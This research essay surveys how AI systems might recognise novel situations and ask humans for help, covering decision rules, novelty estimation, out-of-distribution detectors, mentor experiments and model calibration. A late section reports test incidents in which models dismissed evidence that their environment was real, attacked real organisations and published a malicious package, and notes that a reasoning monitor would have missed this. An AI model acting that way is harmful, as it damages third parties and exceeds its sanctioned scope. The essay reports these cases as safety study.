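The second row of the table uses *maxmin expected utility*, a rule that the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler formalized in 1989. For each option, the agent calculates the expected result under every prior in a set and keeps the worst. It then chooses the option whose worst expected result is best, so it doesn't have to decide which prior is right.

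The rule favours asking only if people understand fairly well what asking would lead to. Suppose the implant makes it unclear how long the patient can safely wait, so that the expected loss from asking could be anywhere from 1 to 20. The worst case for asking is now 20, compared with 10 for scanning, so the AI scans.

*Infra-Bayesianism*, a theory by Kosoy and Alexander Appel, extends this approach to agents that learn. The agent can average over the uncertainties for which it has good odds, such as the ordinary risks of a scan, and use the worst case for the rest. Each member of its set assigns a plan the value

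λ × (expected reward) + b

where λ is a weight and b is a fixed amount. The agent judges the plan by the lowest of these values. When an observation rules out some possible futures, the agent adds the value it had expected from them to b. Without this step, an agent that looks only at the worst remaining case might abandon a plan that was still the best one by its original standard.

Aryal and colleagues built a small infra-Bayesian agent and tested it on a choice between two options. In 99% of runs, the higher-reward option also carried a small chance of losing 1,000. A Bayesian agent that initially gave this danger a probability of 1% suffered the loss in 65% of runs. The infra-Bayesian agent suffered it in 4%, the same as a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. When 99% of runs were safe, however, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent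 with the correct prior, but it never suffered the large loss, while the Bayesian agent did in 1.5% of runs.

The experiment shows the value of not relying on a bad prior, but the designers had told the infra-Bayesian agent that dangerous worlds were possible. The agent therefore faced Knight's problem of unknown probabilities, but not the harder problem of an outcome missing from its set of possibilities.

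In another test, one option gave a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown process could change the probabilities at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second option because its worst case was better. It would have done so even if the first had done better for a long time, because the process could still lower the first option's probability at any step. By the same logic, a hospital AI might keep asking about the implant after 10,000 harmless scans. An agent that treated many things this way could keep asking about them indefinitely, even over centuries, though nobody has tested this.

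### Possibilities that nobody has conceived

Neither a single prior nor a set of priors has to list every way a scan could go wrong, because "serious harm" includes causes nobody has thought of. But the numbers are hard to choose, since the range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 may reflect only the causes people did think of. The designers could widen the range to allow for anything, but asking could also have unforeseen consequences. If the worst case for both options is a loss of 1,000, the maxmin rule gives no reason to prefer either. Infra-Bayesianism partly addresses this problem, because its hypotheses can set limits on what will happen without describing the rest of the world. But those limits still have to hold when something unforeseen happens.

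Economists who study *unawareness* have tried to model decisions by people who know that they haven't thought of everything. In *Unintended Consequences*, Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026) illustrate the problem with a colonial governor in India who pays a bounty for dead cobras. People start breeding cobras for the money, some of the cobras escape, and the city ends up with more snakes than before. The governor had not considered that people might breed cobras, so he had not given it any probability, even a low one.

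In their model, a person who is aware of this limitation gives each action a probability ξ of producing a surprise, and gives surprises a value v* without describing them. For a single decision, the value of an action is

ξ × v* + (1 − ξ) × (its value if nothing surprising happens)

Suppose the hospital AI thinks scanning has a 2% chance of leading to a surprise and asking has no chance. Without a surprise, scanning has an expected loss of 0.5. Its overall expected loss is greater than that of asking if a surprise would cause an average loss of more than 25.5. The AI can now make a decision, but the decision depends on a guess about the loss from something it can't describe. An optimistic guess could even lead it to seek out surprises.

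Schipper (2024), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, shows how to base the probability of a surprise on experience. After T observations, of which k were of something new, the probability that the next will be new is

(α × k + θ)/(T + θ)

θ reflects how much novelty the observer expected at the start, and α reflects how strongly past novelty raises the expectation of more. Suppose the AI has seen 999 implants of 40 kinds, and θ is 1. The chance that the next implant is of a new kind is 0.1% if α = 0 and 2.1% if α = 0.5. The record helps to choose between these two values of α, because with α = 0 the AI should have expected only about seven kinds by now.

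This partly answers an objection by the economists John Kay and Mervyn King, which Lehman and colleagues quote. Kay and King argue that nobody could have given a probability to the invention of the wheel beforehand, because doing so would have meant inventing it. Schipper's observer can give a probability to "something new" without naming the wheel. But the formula assumes that the process producing new things stays much the same. That might hold for implants over a few years, but it is doubtful over centuries in which people, or AI systems, may greatly change how they invent things. The formula also doesn't give the chance that something new will do harm.

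*Reverse Bayesianism*, a principle that Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø introduced in 2013, holds that when people discover a new possibility, the relative odds of the old ones should stay the same. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) states this as π₁(E)/π₁(F) = π₀(E)/π₀(F) for any two events E and F that the person could already describe, where π₀ and π₁ are the probabilities before and after the discovery. If the AI thought a harmless scan 1,999 times as likely as a harmful one and then learned that scans might also erase the implant's data, the ratio would stay at 1,999 to 1. The principle doesn't determine how much probability to give the new outcome.

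It also seems wrong in the cobra case. The governor could already describe "fewer snakes" and "more snakes", and once he thought of breeding, he should have changed the relative odds he gave them. A discovery about the implant might likewise change the odds of a harmful scan, and so overturn earlier decisions not to ask for help.

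## How many questions an AI would ask over centuries

The share of decisions on which an AI needs to ask for help can fall towards zero while the total number of questions keeps growing. So some people expect the AI to become nearly self-sufficient, because it will eventually have seen almost everything, and others expect it to never stop meeting new situations, and both can be right.

Suppose an AI asks one question about each new kind of situation, and that it has met N^0.7 kinds after N decisions. After a million decisions, it has asked about 16,000 questions and is asking roughly once every 90 decisions. After a trillion, it has asked about 250 million questions and is asking roughly once every 5,700 decisions. The total number of questions has grown about 16,000-fold, even though the AI asks 63 times less often.

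Nobody has measured how many questions a general-purpose AI would ask over centuries. But statisticians can estimate how much remains unseen, and other fields have long records of novelty.

### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

While breaking German codes in the Second World War, Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good worked out a simple way to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. It is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations. If an AI has handled 10,000 cases and 300 of them were the only one of their kind, the chance is about 3%. This works because, if the cases came in random order, the latest case had a 3% chance of being one of those 300, and so of being new when it arrived. The next case should have about the same chance of being new.

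Looking further ahead is harder. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2015) describes how the naturalist Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya in the 1940s. He had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on, and wanted to know how many new species he would find in another two years. Good and his colleague Toulmin later found that the answer is the alternating sum 118 − 74 + 44 − …, which comes to 75. Their general formula gives about 45 new species for a single extra year, so the second year would add only about 30.

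The formula breaks down for periods longer than the original one. For four more years, it predicts 8,388 new species from Corbet's table, which lists only 435. Without the table's last column, the answer would be minus 188,220. Orlitsky and colleagues found better formulas, and proved that without further assumptions no method can predict much further ahead than log n times the existing record, where n is the number of past observations. With a billion past observations, and ignoring a constant factor, their error bound for a period five times as long as the record is about 4% of the number of future observations. For a period twenty times as long, it is about 41%, hardly better than always guessing that half of the future observations will be new.

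To go beyond that, forecasters have to assume a pattern. Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, assumes a power law, as other researchers have, and estimates its exponent by dividing the number of kinds seen only once by the total number seen. If an AI has met a million kinds of situation, 700,000 of them only once, the exponent is 0.7. If the AI then makes twenty times as many further decisions as it has made so far, it should meet about 7.4 million new kinds.

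Like Schipper's formula, these methods assume that the source of new things stays the same. Corbet's rare butterflies already lived in Malaya when he was collecting, but an AI would later encounter technologies that did not exist in its first decade, so a forecast based on that decade could be far too low.

### Measured rates of novelty

At the start of a book, nearly every word is appearing for the first time, but new words become rarer as the book goes on. *Heaps' law* describes this with the formula D(N) ~ N^β, where D(N) is the number of different words among the first N and β is usually less than 1. The rate of new words therefore falls in proportion to N^(β−1). The law is named after Harold Stanley Heaps, though *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's laws are determined by the expansion* (2018) credits its discovery to the linguist Gustav Herdan.

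Tria, Loreto and colleagues (2013), in *The dynamics of correlated novelties*, found the same pattern in several records of human activity. The exponent was 0.45 for words in books, 0.56 for artists on the music site Last.fm, 0.77 for edits to Wikipedia pages and 0.78 for the tags people gave to web bookmarks. When the number of observations grows a million-fold, the rate of novelty falls about 2,000-fold with an exponent of 0.45, but only 21-fold with an exponent of 0.78.

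They explain the law with an urn of coloured balls. Each ball drawn goes back with ρ more of the same colour. If its colour has never been drawn before, ν + 1 balls in new colours are also added, because one novelty makes others possible. When ν is smaller than ρ, the number of colours drawn after N draws grows as N^(ν/ρ), which is Heaps' law. When ν is larger than ρ, new colours never become rare. With ν = 10 and ρ = 8, for example, about 18% of draws are new however long the drawing continues.

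Web searches look more like this second case. Google said that 25% of searches were new to it in 2007 and 15% in 2013, and it still gave the figure as 15% in 2022, according to Search Engine Roundtable (2022). Google's John Mueller has since said that the share stays around 15% whenever the company recalculates it, although he had expected people to end up asking the same things, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Revisits 15% Unseen Queries Statistic In Context Of AI Search*. Search Engine Land's *Google now sees more than 5 trillion searches per year* (2025) reports that annual searches rose from about 1.2 trillion in 2012 to more than 5 trillion in 2025. At 15%, new searches rose from about 180 billion a year to more than 750 billion.

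A search counts as new even if it's only a new misspelling, so a new search isn't necessarily a new situation. Google also answers these searches without asking a human. Still, the figure shows that the share of new cases can stay constant for over a decade at enormous volume, at least when such small differences count as new.

The longest record is for technology. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) covers US patents from 1790 to 2010. Patent examiners label each invention with codes for the technologies that make it new. Until about 1870, the number of codes grew along with the number of patents. After that, new codes became rare, and the total number of codes has risen only from about 150,000 in the late nineteenth century to about 161,000. But throughout the two centuries, around 60% of patents used a combination of codes that no earlier patent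 had used.

So technological novelty had almost run out by one measure and had not slowed at all by the other. The first measure probably understates novelty, because when examiners add a code, they also apply it to any old patents that fit. Some technologies therefore appear in the record long before anyone recognised them as distinct, and an AI working in 1880 would not have had that hindsight. The 60% may overstate everyday novelty, since an invention has to be new to get a patent.

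### What the query bound allows in the long run

The guarantee in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* limits the number of questions over T decisions to the order of

T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) × D^n

with constants and logarithms left out. As before, n is how many numbers describe a situation, and D is the greatest distance between any two, or the *diameter*. The table shows what this allows over a trillion decisions if the diameter is 1, and how much the diameter can grow before the bound stops being sublinear.

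| Numbers describing a situation | Share of a trillion decisions with a question | Most the diameter can grow while decisions grow a million-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10-fold |
| 2 | 6% | 2-fold |
| 10 | 52% | 3% |

With ten numbers, the share would not fall to 1% until the AI had made 10^84 decisions. The algorithm asks at random at these rates, however familiar the situation, so it would ask roughly this often in practice. Another algorithm might need fewer random checks.

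The last column matters more over centuries, because the range of situations is unlikely to stay fixed. Since ChatGPT's launch, people have started using it for a broader range of tasks, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). If the diameter grows as T^a, the bound stops being sublinear at a = 1/(n(4n+2)), which is 1/6 for one number and 1/420 for ten. The paper also gives a more detailed bound that leaves the threshold open. With a looser threshold, this bound stays sublinear for any a below 1/(n(n+1)), which is 1/2 for one number and 1/110 for ten, but the AI's extra risk then shrinks more slowly as T grows.

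Beyond these limits the guarantee no longer holds, but the number of questions would not necessarily become very large. The factor D^n is an upper bound that allows for situations anywhere in the space, and real situations probably occupy only a small part of it. For example, most combinations of ten measurements of a patient never occur in a living person.

### Questions compared with people

If 10,000 people each answered one question a minute for 2,000 hours a year, they would give 1.2 billion answers a year. At that rate, they would need about 8 years to answer the questions in the table's first row and about 430 years to answer those in the last row.

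How much of an AI's work 10,000 people could cover depends on how many decisions it makes. If each copy of the AI made one decision a second, they could answer a question about every decision made by 38 copies. But AI use is already far more than that. Customers' software sent about 7 billion tokens (pieces of words) a minute through Google's models in the third quarter of 2025, according to Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025). A year later the figure was nearly 32 billion, Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. If one decision takes 1,000 tokens, this traffic, which is only one company's through one channel, amounts to about 17 trillion decisions a year. The 10,000 people could answer a question about one in every 14,000 of them.

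The next table starts with a smaller number, one trillion decisions in the first year, and assumes one question for each new kind of situation. It extends short-term patterns over a century, so it shows how much the assumptions matter and is not a forecast.

| Kinds met after N decisions | Questions in year 1 | Year 100, if use is steady | Year 100, if use grows 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| N^0.45 (as for words in books) | 250,000 | 9,000 | 2.2 million |
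| N^0.7 | 250 million | 44 million | 64 billion |
| N^0.78 (as for bookmark tags) | 2.3 billion | 650 million | 1.7 trillion |
| 15% of N (as for searches) | 150 billion | 150 billion | 1,900 trillion |

If use is steady, the number of questions falls in every row but the last, and 10,000 people could eventually answer all the questions in the first three. But if use grows, the share of decisions that prompt a question in the second row falls from one in 4,000 to one in 195,000 over the century, and yet from the 41st year onwards the questions outnumber the 1.2 billion answers.

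Society might cope with this by employing more people. About 535,000 people could give 64 billion one-minute answers a year, and a rich country could probably find that many. But a minute seems very short for a question without precedent. At an hour each, the same questions would occupy 32 million people. In the bottom row, even one-minute answers would require nearly 16 billion people, about twice the world's present population.

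Yearly totals also hide peaks. Tria and colleagues found that related events come in clusters, as when someone discovers a musician and then listens to many of their songs. Santoro, Petri and Tria (2025), in *Universalities in the Avalanche Dynamics of Novelties and Non-Novelties*, show that systems that look alike under Heaps' law can differ in their bursts of novelty. A new disease might raise thousands of connected questions in a week, and mentors with only enough time for an average week would fall behind when the answers were most urgent.

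### Making each answer go further

The simplest way to ask fewer questions is to share answers. If a thousand hospital AIs encounter the same new implant, one answer can serve all of them. The similarity-based algorithm extends this by reusing an answer for any case close enough to the original. People can also give general rulings, such as "don't scan anyone with an unfamiliar metal implant until the manufacturer has confirmed that it is safe".

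If each answer covered 100 kinds of situation instead of one, the AI would ask a hundredth as many questions in any given year. But in the second row of the table, where decisions grow 10% a year, questions eventually grow 6.9% a year, which would cancel that reduction after about 69 years. To keep the number of questions down for centuries, answers would have to become steadily broader, and a broader answer is more likely to cover a case that the person who gave it would have decided differently.

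The patent record suggests a more lasting way to reduce the number of questions. If people could rule on each basic technology and the AI could work out the combinations, it would have few new questions after the first 150,000 or so. This works only if the technologies don't interact. An implant and a drug, for example, might each be safe alone but dangerous together. The 161,000 patent codes form about 13 billion pairs, which 10,000 people could rule on in 11 years at a minute per pair. Groups of three would take them about 580,000 years. Inventors have used only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations, so people wouldn't need to rule on them all, but the AI would still have to recognise which ones need a ruling.

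### Asking the important questions first

When an AI has more questions than people will answer, the order in which it asks them matters. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Nate Soares, a researcher at MIRI, illustrates the danger with an AI that has learned from labelled examples of good outcomes and asks its programmers about what the examples leave ambiguous. It spends a week asking about wind patterns and another asking about differences in elevation. The programmers lose interest long before it asks whether the human-shaped things in its plans need to have brains.

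People find it obvious that brains matter more than mountains, but the AI may not. Soares thinks there may be a compact rule for finding the most important ambiguities, and research on how people learn concepts offers a possible starting point. A child who has seen three different horses takes "horse" to mean all horses, and doesn't ask whether it means all animals or all horses except Clydesdales. The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum explains that if the word covered all animals, it would be a suspicious coincidence for all three examples to be horses, and that a common word is unlikely to leave out one breed. An AI with similar expectations could skip many trivial questions.

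As with the vase, a current language model would probably get this case right, but it might not get cases right that nobody has written about. In the second row of the table, after a century of growth, 10,000 people could answer fewer than 2% of the year's questions, so which questions they saw would depend on how the AI ranked them.

An AI that ranked questions about new refrigerants in 1930 would presumably have put fire and poisoning near the top. Chemists first proposed in 1974 that the new gases could destroy the ozone layer. The mentors could guard against such oversights by setting aside a tenth of their time for questions picked at random, but any one low-ranked question would still have only about a one in 500 chance of reaching them in a given year.

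## Whether an AI can tell that a situation is new to it

An AI can ask for help with a new situation only if it notices that the situation is new. Researchers have built many novelty detectors that work reasonably well on standard tests. They tend to fail when something new resembles the training examples in every way that mattered during training. When change is slow, new situations may keep resembling the examples in this way for a long time.

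### How detectors work

Most detectors rely on a neural network trained for another purpose, such as sorting pictures into classes. The network converts each picture into a list of numbers called *features*, then uses the features to give each class a probability.

The simplest detectors use the network's confidence, meaning the highest of these probabilities. Suppose a network knows only cats, trucks and aeroplanes. The detector treats a picture as familiar if the network gives it a 98% probability of being a cat, and as new if the three probabilities are 40%, 35% and 25%. Other detectors measure distance in feature space. They calculate the average features of each class in training, and flag a picture whose features are far from all of these averages. Density models, which don't need classes, learn how probable each kind of input is in the training data as a whole and flag the improbable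 ones.

Researchers usually score a detector by its AUROC, the "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, give a definition that amounts to this:

AUROC = P(s(new) > s(familiar)) + ½ × P(s(new) = s(familiar))

Here s is the novelty score, and the probabilities are for one new and one familiar input picked at random. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Suppose a detector gives three familiar pictures scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and two new ones scores of 0.3 and 0.8. The new picture has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. The AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold or on how rare new inputs are, though both matter a great deal when the detector is used.

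### Unsure is not the same as unfamiliar

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether a distance-based detector could pick out pictures of dogs. The detector's AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance. The network only had to tell cats from vehicles, and dogs share almost all the traits that distinguish them, such as fur and legs. Training did not require it to learn how cats differ from dogs, so its features for the two largely overlapped.

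Another problem with confidence is that it reflects doubt about which familiar label is right. A photograph of a desk with a computer on it may be ordinary, but a network that must choose one label will be unsure. ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has many such pictures. Li and colleagues found that confidence-based detectors had an AUROC of only about 0.6 when distinguishing them from pictures of things outside ImageNet's classes. Networks also made the opposite error, and were as confident about pictures of striped patterns, which they had never trained on, as about familiar pictures.

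Li and colleagues tested confidence-based detectors on 14 networks, with the threshold set so that the detectors accepted 95% of familiar pictures as familiar. On average, the detectors also accepted over 60% of the new pictures. If one input in a thousand is new, a million inputs would include 1,000 new ones. A detector like this would catch fewer than 400 of them and raise about 50,000 false alarms, so a mentor would have to look at more than 120 requests, on average, to find one that concerned anything new.

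They found similar failures with text. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted as familiar more than 90% of the examples from two other collections. One of these collections poses the same task with sentences based on picture captions, so failing to flag it may do little harm. A cat-and-vehicle classifier that accepts a dog, by contrast, will always mislabel it.

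### How much better a detector could be

Li and colleagues tested whether better detectors could fix this. They took networks trained on ImageNet and trained a simple classifier on the networks' features for both familiar and new pictures, with labels saying which were which. Even with these labels, which no real detector could have, this "oracle" could not fully separate the two groups in the harder collections. They call the shortfall irreducible error, because a detector can't use a difference that the features don't contain.

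Even the largest network tested, trained on internet-scale data, had an irreducible error above 5% for new pictures that closely resembled ImageNet's. The oracle could only draw a straight boundary through feature space, so a more flexible one might have done somewhat better. But the best existing detectors did much worse than the oracle, mostly because they had no way to pick out the useful features. When the researchers chose the most useful combinations of features for a particular collection of new pictures, the AUROC of a distance-based detector rose by more than 10 points on average, but those combinations made detection worse on other collections.

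Several obvious remedies have the same problem. One is to train the network with an extra class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, since they resemble cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice.

Another remedy is to compare many models that all fit the training data and treat disagreement between their predictions as a sign of novelty. But as the models are trained on more familiar data, their predictions become more alike on all inputs, including unfamiliar ones. In an experiment with aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, adding more familiar data made novelty detection worse. This is worrying for an AI that would keep learning from mostly ordinary cases for decades, though the experiment involved a single small classifier.

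Even an accurate density model can be a poor detector. Li and colleagues use an example in which familiar readings average 0 and new ones average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A correct model of the familiar readings gives −2 and 2 the same novelty score, although new readings are rarely negative. Its AUROC is about 0.86. A badly wrong model that centred familiar readings far below zero would give higher readings higher novelty scores, and its AUROC would be about 0.92. The wrong model does better only because the new readings happen to be higher than the familiar ones, and nobody could choose its error deliberately without knowing where the new readings would fall.

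All these picture tests compare two fixed collections, so the new things arrive all at once. The result with dogs probably applies to slow change as well. A distinction that becomes important in eighty years may have been useless for the original training task. If so, training would not have rewarded the network for learning it, and gradual change won't make it easier to detect.

### What the learnability theorems rule out and permit

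Fang and colleagues study what any detector could achieve in principle. The learner trains only on familiar examples and then faces a mixture of familiar and new inputs. Detection is *learnable* if some algorithm approaches the best possible performance as familiar examples accumulate, for every combination of familiar and new sources in a given family.

If the family includes every combination, no algorithm can succeed. Familiar and new inputs may overlap, as when an old disease and a new one produce identical X-rays. Ruling out overlap isn't always enough. For detectors built from standard fully connected neural networks, detection without overlap can be learned if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures of a fixed size meet this condition, but even black-and-white pictures of 10 by 10 pixels come in about 10^30 versions, so meeting it helps little in practice.

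Fang and colleagues also prove that detection is learnable under some conditions. They conclude that it is learnable for images when the new images clearly differ from familiar ones in both subject and style, and that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more hopeful about practical cases. They prove that a lack of overlap between new and familiar situations is not enough to make detection learnable, even with no preset limit on the number of examples. But detection becomes learnable if every new situation is more than some fixed distance g from every possible familiar one. The detector can then accept anything within g of a known example and flag everything else. It never misses a new situation, and its false alarms become rare as examples accumulate. If the familiar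 region also has a limited size, the detector's designers can work out beforehand how many examples they need.

The rule resembles the distance check in Plaut, Zhu and Russell's algorithm, and it can miss slow change. Suppose g is 0.5 and typical situations move 0.02 further from the original ones each year. There is then no gap between familiar and new situations. A detector that keeps only its original examples accepts situations that have moved by up to 0.5, so it may raise no alarm for the first 25 years. A detector that adds each year's accepted cases to its examples always has one about 0.02 away, so it never raises an alarm. After a century, the situations have moved four times as far as the gap that was supposed to separate new from familiar. The theorem is still true, but its assumption no longer holds, so it gives the designers no guarantee.

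Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do better in practice than in theory because real data and standard tests have properties that make detection easier, such as gaps. Anyone relying on this better performance for a century would need a reason to expect the gaps to last.

### An agent that asked at the wall

When an agent asks for help matters as much as whether it asks. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in CoinRun, with an agent that had only seen coins at the right-hand end of a level. The mentor was a second agent trained with coins in random places. At each step, the first agent could ask it for the next move.

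The researchers tried five ways of measuring uncertainty from the agent's probabilities for its moves. With each of them, the agent collected more coins than an agent that never asked for help, even when requests were rare. But it made most of its requests at the right-hand wall, after it had run past the coin. It rarely asked when it came across the coin, whose position in the middle of the level was the actual difference from training.

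Next they tried Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that learns to fit familiar observations into the smallest possible sphere and scores new ones by their distance from the centre. It did only slightly better than the five uncertainty measures when given raw images, but clearly better when given the agent's internal features. They also compared these methods with asking for help at random, with the same chance at every step. Random asking clearly beat the uncertainty measures and roughly matched the anomaly detectors. Trinh and colleagues suspect it worked because it spread requests over the whole level, so the mentor often stepped in before the agent had missed the coin.

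To see what the detectors were missing, Trinh and colleagues trained two more versions directly on the changed levels, which a real designer couldn't do. The version that used the game image asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The version that used only the agent's internal features asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent, mostly near ledges, where coins were often found. This strategy worked well but didn't depend on seeing coins. They conclude that the agent's features probably didn't represent the coin at all. The agent had never had to detect the coin, much as the picture network had never had to distinguish cats from dogs.

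In a follow-up by Czempin and others (2026), the mentor, once asked, took over for the rest of the level. Plaut reports that anomaly detection and disagreement between several networks did no better in this setup than deciding at random at the start of each level whether to ask. The two best methods were a threshold on the agent's highest move probability and a fixed chance of asking at every step.

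The effect of a fixed chance of asking for help depends on how long a level lasts. With a 1% chance per step, the agent asks in 39% of levels that would end after 50 steps and in 95% of those that would last 300. Reaching the coin ends the level, so an agent that has missed it stays longer and is more likely to ask. The method therefore works like a rule to ask for help after a long time without success. Plaut points out that it succeeds only because reaching the wall is harmless. He suggests changing the game so that the wrong goal kills the agent. A request after a long delay would then usually come too late.

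The rule also depends on some sign of failure. If people's wishes diverged from an AI's goal over several decades, the AI might keep finishing its tasks on time, and nothing would prompt it to ask for help.

These results come from one game. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) later introduced a benchmark that covers a wider range of environments. It is deliberately hard, because the agent has no contact with experts during training and must decide when to hand over control in conditions it has never encountered.

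Detectors have done much better with some robots. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) tested them on robots controlled by models that take in both images and instructions. A small network trained on the robots' failures in three tasks had an AUROC between 0.943 and 0.978 on tasks outside its training. Performance was less steady elsewhere, and in one comparison the AUROC fell from 0.976 to 0.761 when the detector had no training examples of the same kind, which the paper attributes to memorization. The good results suggest that signs of failure can carry over from one robot task to another. But the detector had to learn from recorded failures, and there would be none for a new kind of catastrophe.

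### What language models' confidence reveals

A language model gives a probability to each possible next piece of text. On a multiple-choice question, it gives a probability to each of the letters A, B, C and D. A calibrated model would be right on 80% of the questions where it gave its answer a probability of 80%.

Plaut and collaborators tested 15 language models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. Earlier work had found that base models, which have only learned to predict text, are well calibrated and become more so as they improve. Models trained further to work as chat assistants are not well calibrated, and Plaut's group found that more capable ones were no better calibrated than weaker ones.

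Yet in both types, right answers tended to have higher probabilities than wrong ones, and this tendency was stronger in more capable models. Plaut gives the example of a model that always assigns 0.9 to its answer when it is right and 0.8 when it is wrong. Its probabilities are badly calibrated, since answers at 0.8 are never right. But a designer who noticed the pattern could have the model ask for help whenever the probability is below 0.85, which would catch every error. Plaut concludes that the later training distorts the information about uncertainty without erasing it.

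For an AI that asks for help, this is fairly good news. A rule such as "ask if the chance of error exceeds 5%" would fail if the AI took its own probabilities at face value, but people could find a suitable cut-off by checking a sample of its answers. They could do so only for kinds of question to which somebody already knows the answers. (Those who think that some novelties have no well-founded probability would add that there is nothing for such an estimate to match.)

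A model that could tell when it was likely to be wrong might still guess. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures this with factual questions on many topics. Its "hallucination rate" considers only the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, and is the share of those that it answers wrongly instead of declining to answer. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The following month, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that were public or had become too easy, added new ones and corrected others, so later rates aren't strictly comparable with these.

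On the revised test, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the rate at 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put it at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. If two models each answered 60 out of 100 questions correctly, one with a rate of 59% would get about 24 of the other 40 wrong, while one with a rate of 4% would get one or two wrong and decline the rest.

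GPT-6.2 Astra answered a larger share of questions correctly than any model except Claude Fable 5.2, so a model can know a lot and still guess at most of what it doesn't know. The range from 4% to 59% among leading models suggests that guessing depends heavily on how developers train them, and that developers could reduce it a lot. But these questions have settled answers, whereas slow change mostly produces errors in which a model's knowledge goes out of date without the model becoming less confident. For example, a model that learned who led a country before an election may confidently give the old name afterward.

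Agents that carry out tasks must also decide whom or what to ask. When a customer wants to change "the flight", an agent should ask the customer if it is unsure which flight they mean, but check the booking system if it is unsure whether the new flight has seats. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) trained a separate model to handle such choices in retail and airline tasks. With the same uncertainty thresholds throughout, the model raised the success rates of three agents to 28%, 40% and 48%, so more capable agents still benefited from help in deciding when to ask. However, these rates measure completed tasks, and an agent may fail for many reasons other than asking the wrong question.

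### Signs that models explained away

Over a longer task, a language model can gather evidence about what kind of environment it is in, but this can go wrong. In cybersecurity tests in 2026, several Claude models had to find a piece of secret text by breaking into another machine in a fictional scenario. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected, and they broke into real organisations' systems.

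Anthropic, which develops the models, reported three such incidents in July after reviewing 141,006 test runs. It considered them closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour, because the models had kept writing that the internet was simulated. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, added a fourth incident and revised this view. It found that the models had tended to disregard or misinterpret considerable evidence that the internet was real.

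The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most software written in Python, and fifteen systems installed it. Anthropic's investigators re-ran the model from various points in the record, changing the evidence to make it clearer that the surroundings were real. The model then acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The investigators also showed individual outputs from the incident to separate copies of the model, without the rest of the task. These copies were much more likely to recognise the signs of a real system. The model was therefore able to interpret the evidence, but it did so differently while trying to finish the task.

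An internal research model spent a long time testing whether it was on the real internet, and wrongly concluded that it was on a full replica. It later realised its mistake and stopped its attack immediately, but this may have been luck, because it continued in most re-runs. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, and almost never questioned this. When investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.

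In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The improvement is hard to interpret because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true this time.

Anthropic says that pre-release testing had never included an exercise that combined mixed signs of simulation and reality with no permitted solution, so the combination was new to the testers as well as the models. An AI supervisor might not have helped either. One automatic monitor, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to classify the surroundings as simulated.

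The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so applying their results to decades is an extrapolation. But a slow change would also produce evidence in small pieces, most with an innocent explanation. Asking a fresh copy of the model about each piece seems a sensible precaution, because the separate copies did much better. For slow change, the copy would also need to see old records, since a single observation can't show a trend.

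### Putting the unusual into words

The best reason for optimism is that current models have learned far more than the networks in most detection experiments. A classifier trained only on cats and vehicles can't represent a dog, but a model with broader training can recognise the dog and report that it fits neither category. Li and colleagues, who are otherwise pessimistic, found that training on larger and more varied collections improves detection, because the networks learn more of the features that distinguish new things from familiar ones. But progress on the hardest cases was very slow.

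A description in words is also more useful to a mentor than a score. A doctor who reads "There is an implant here that isn't in the manual" knows what to look at, which a novelty score of 0.8 wouldn't show. The AI can also use its knowledge to decide that a yellow tablecloth doesn't matter, which would help with nuisance novelty.

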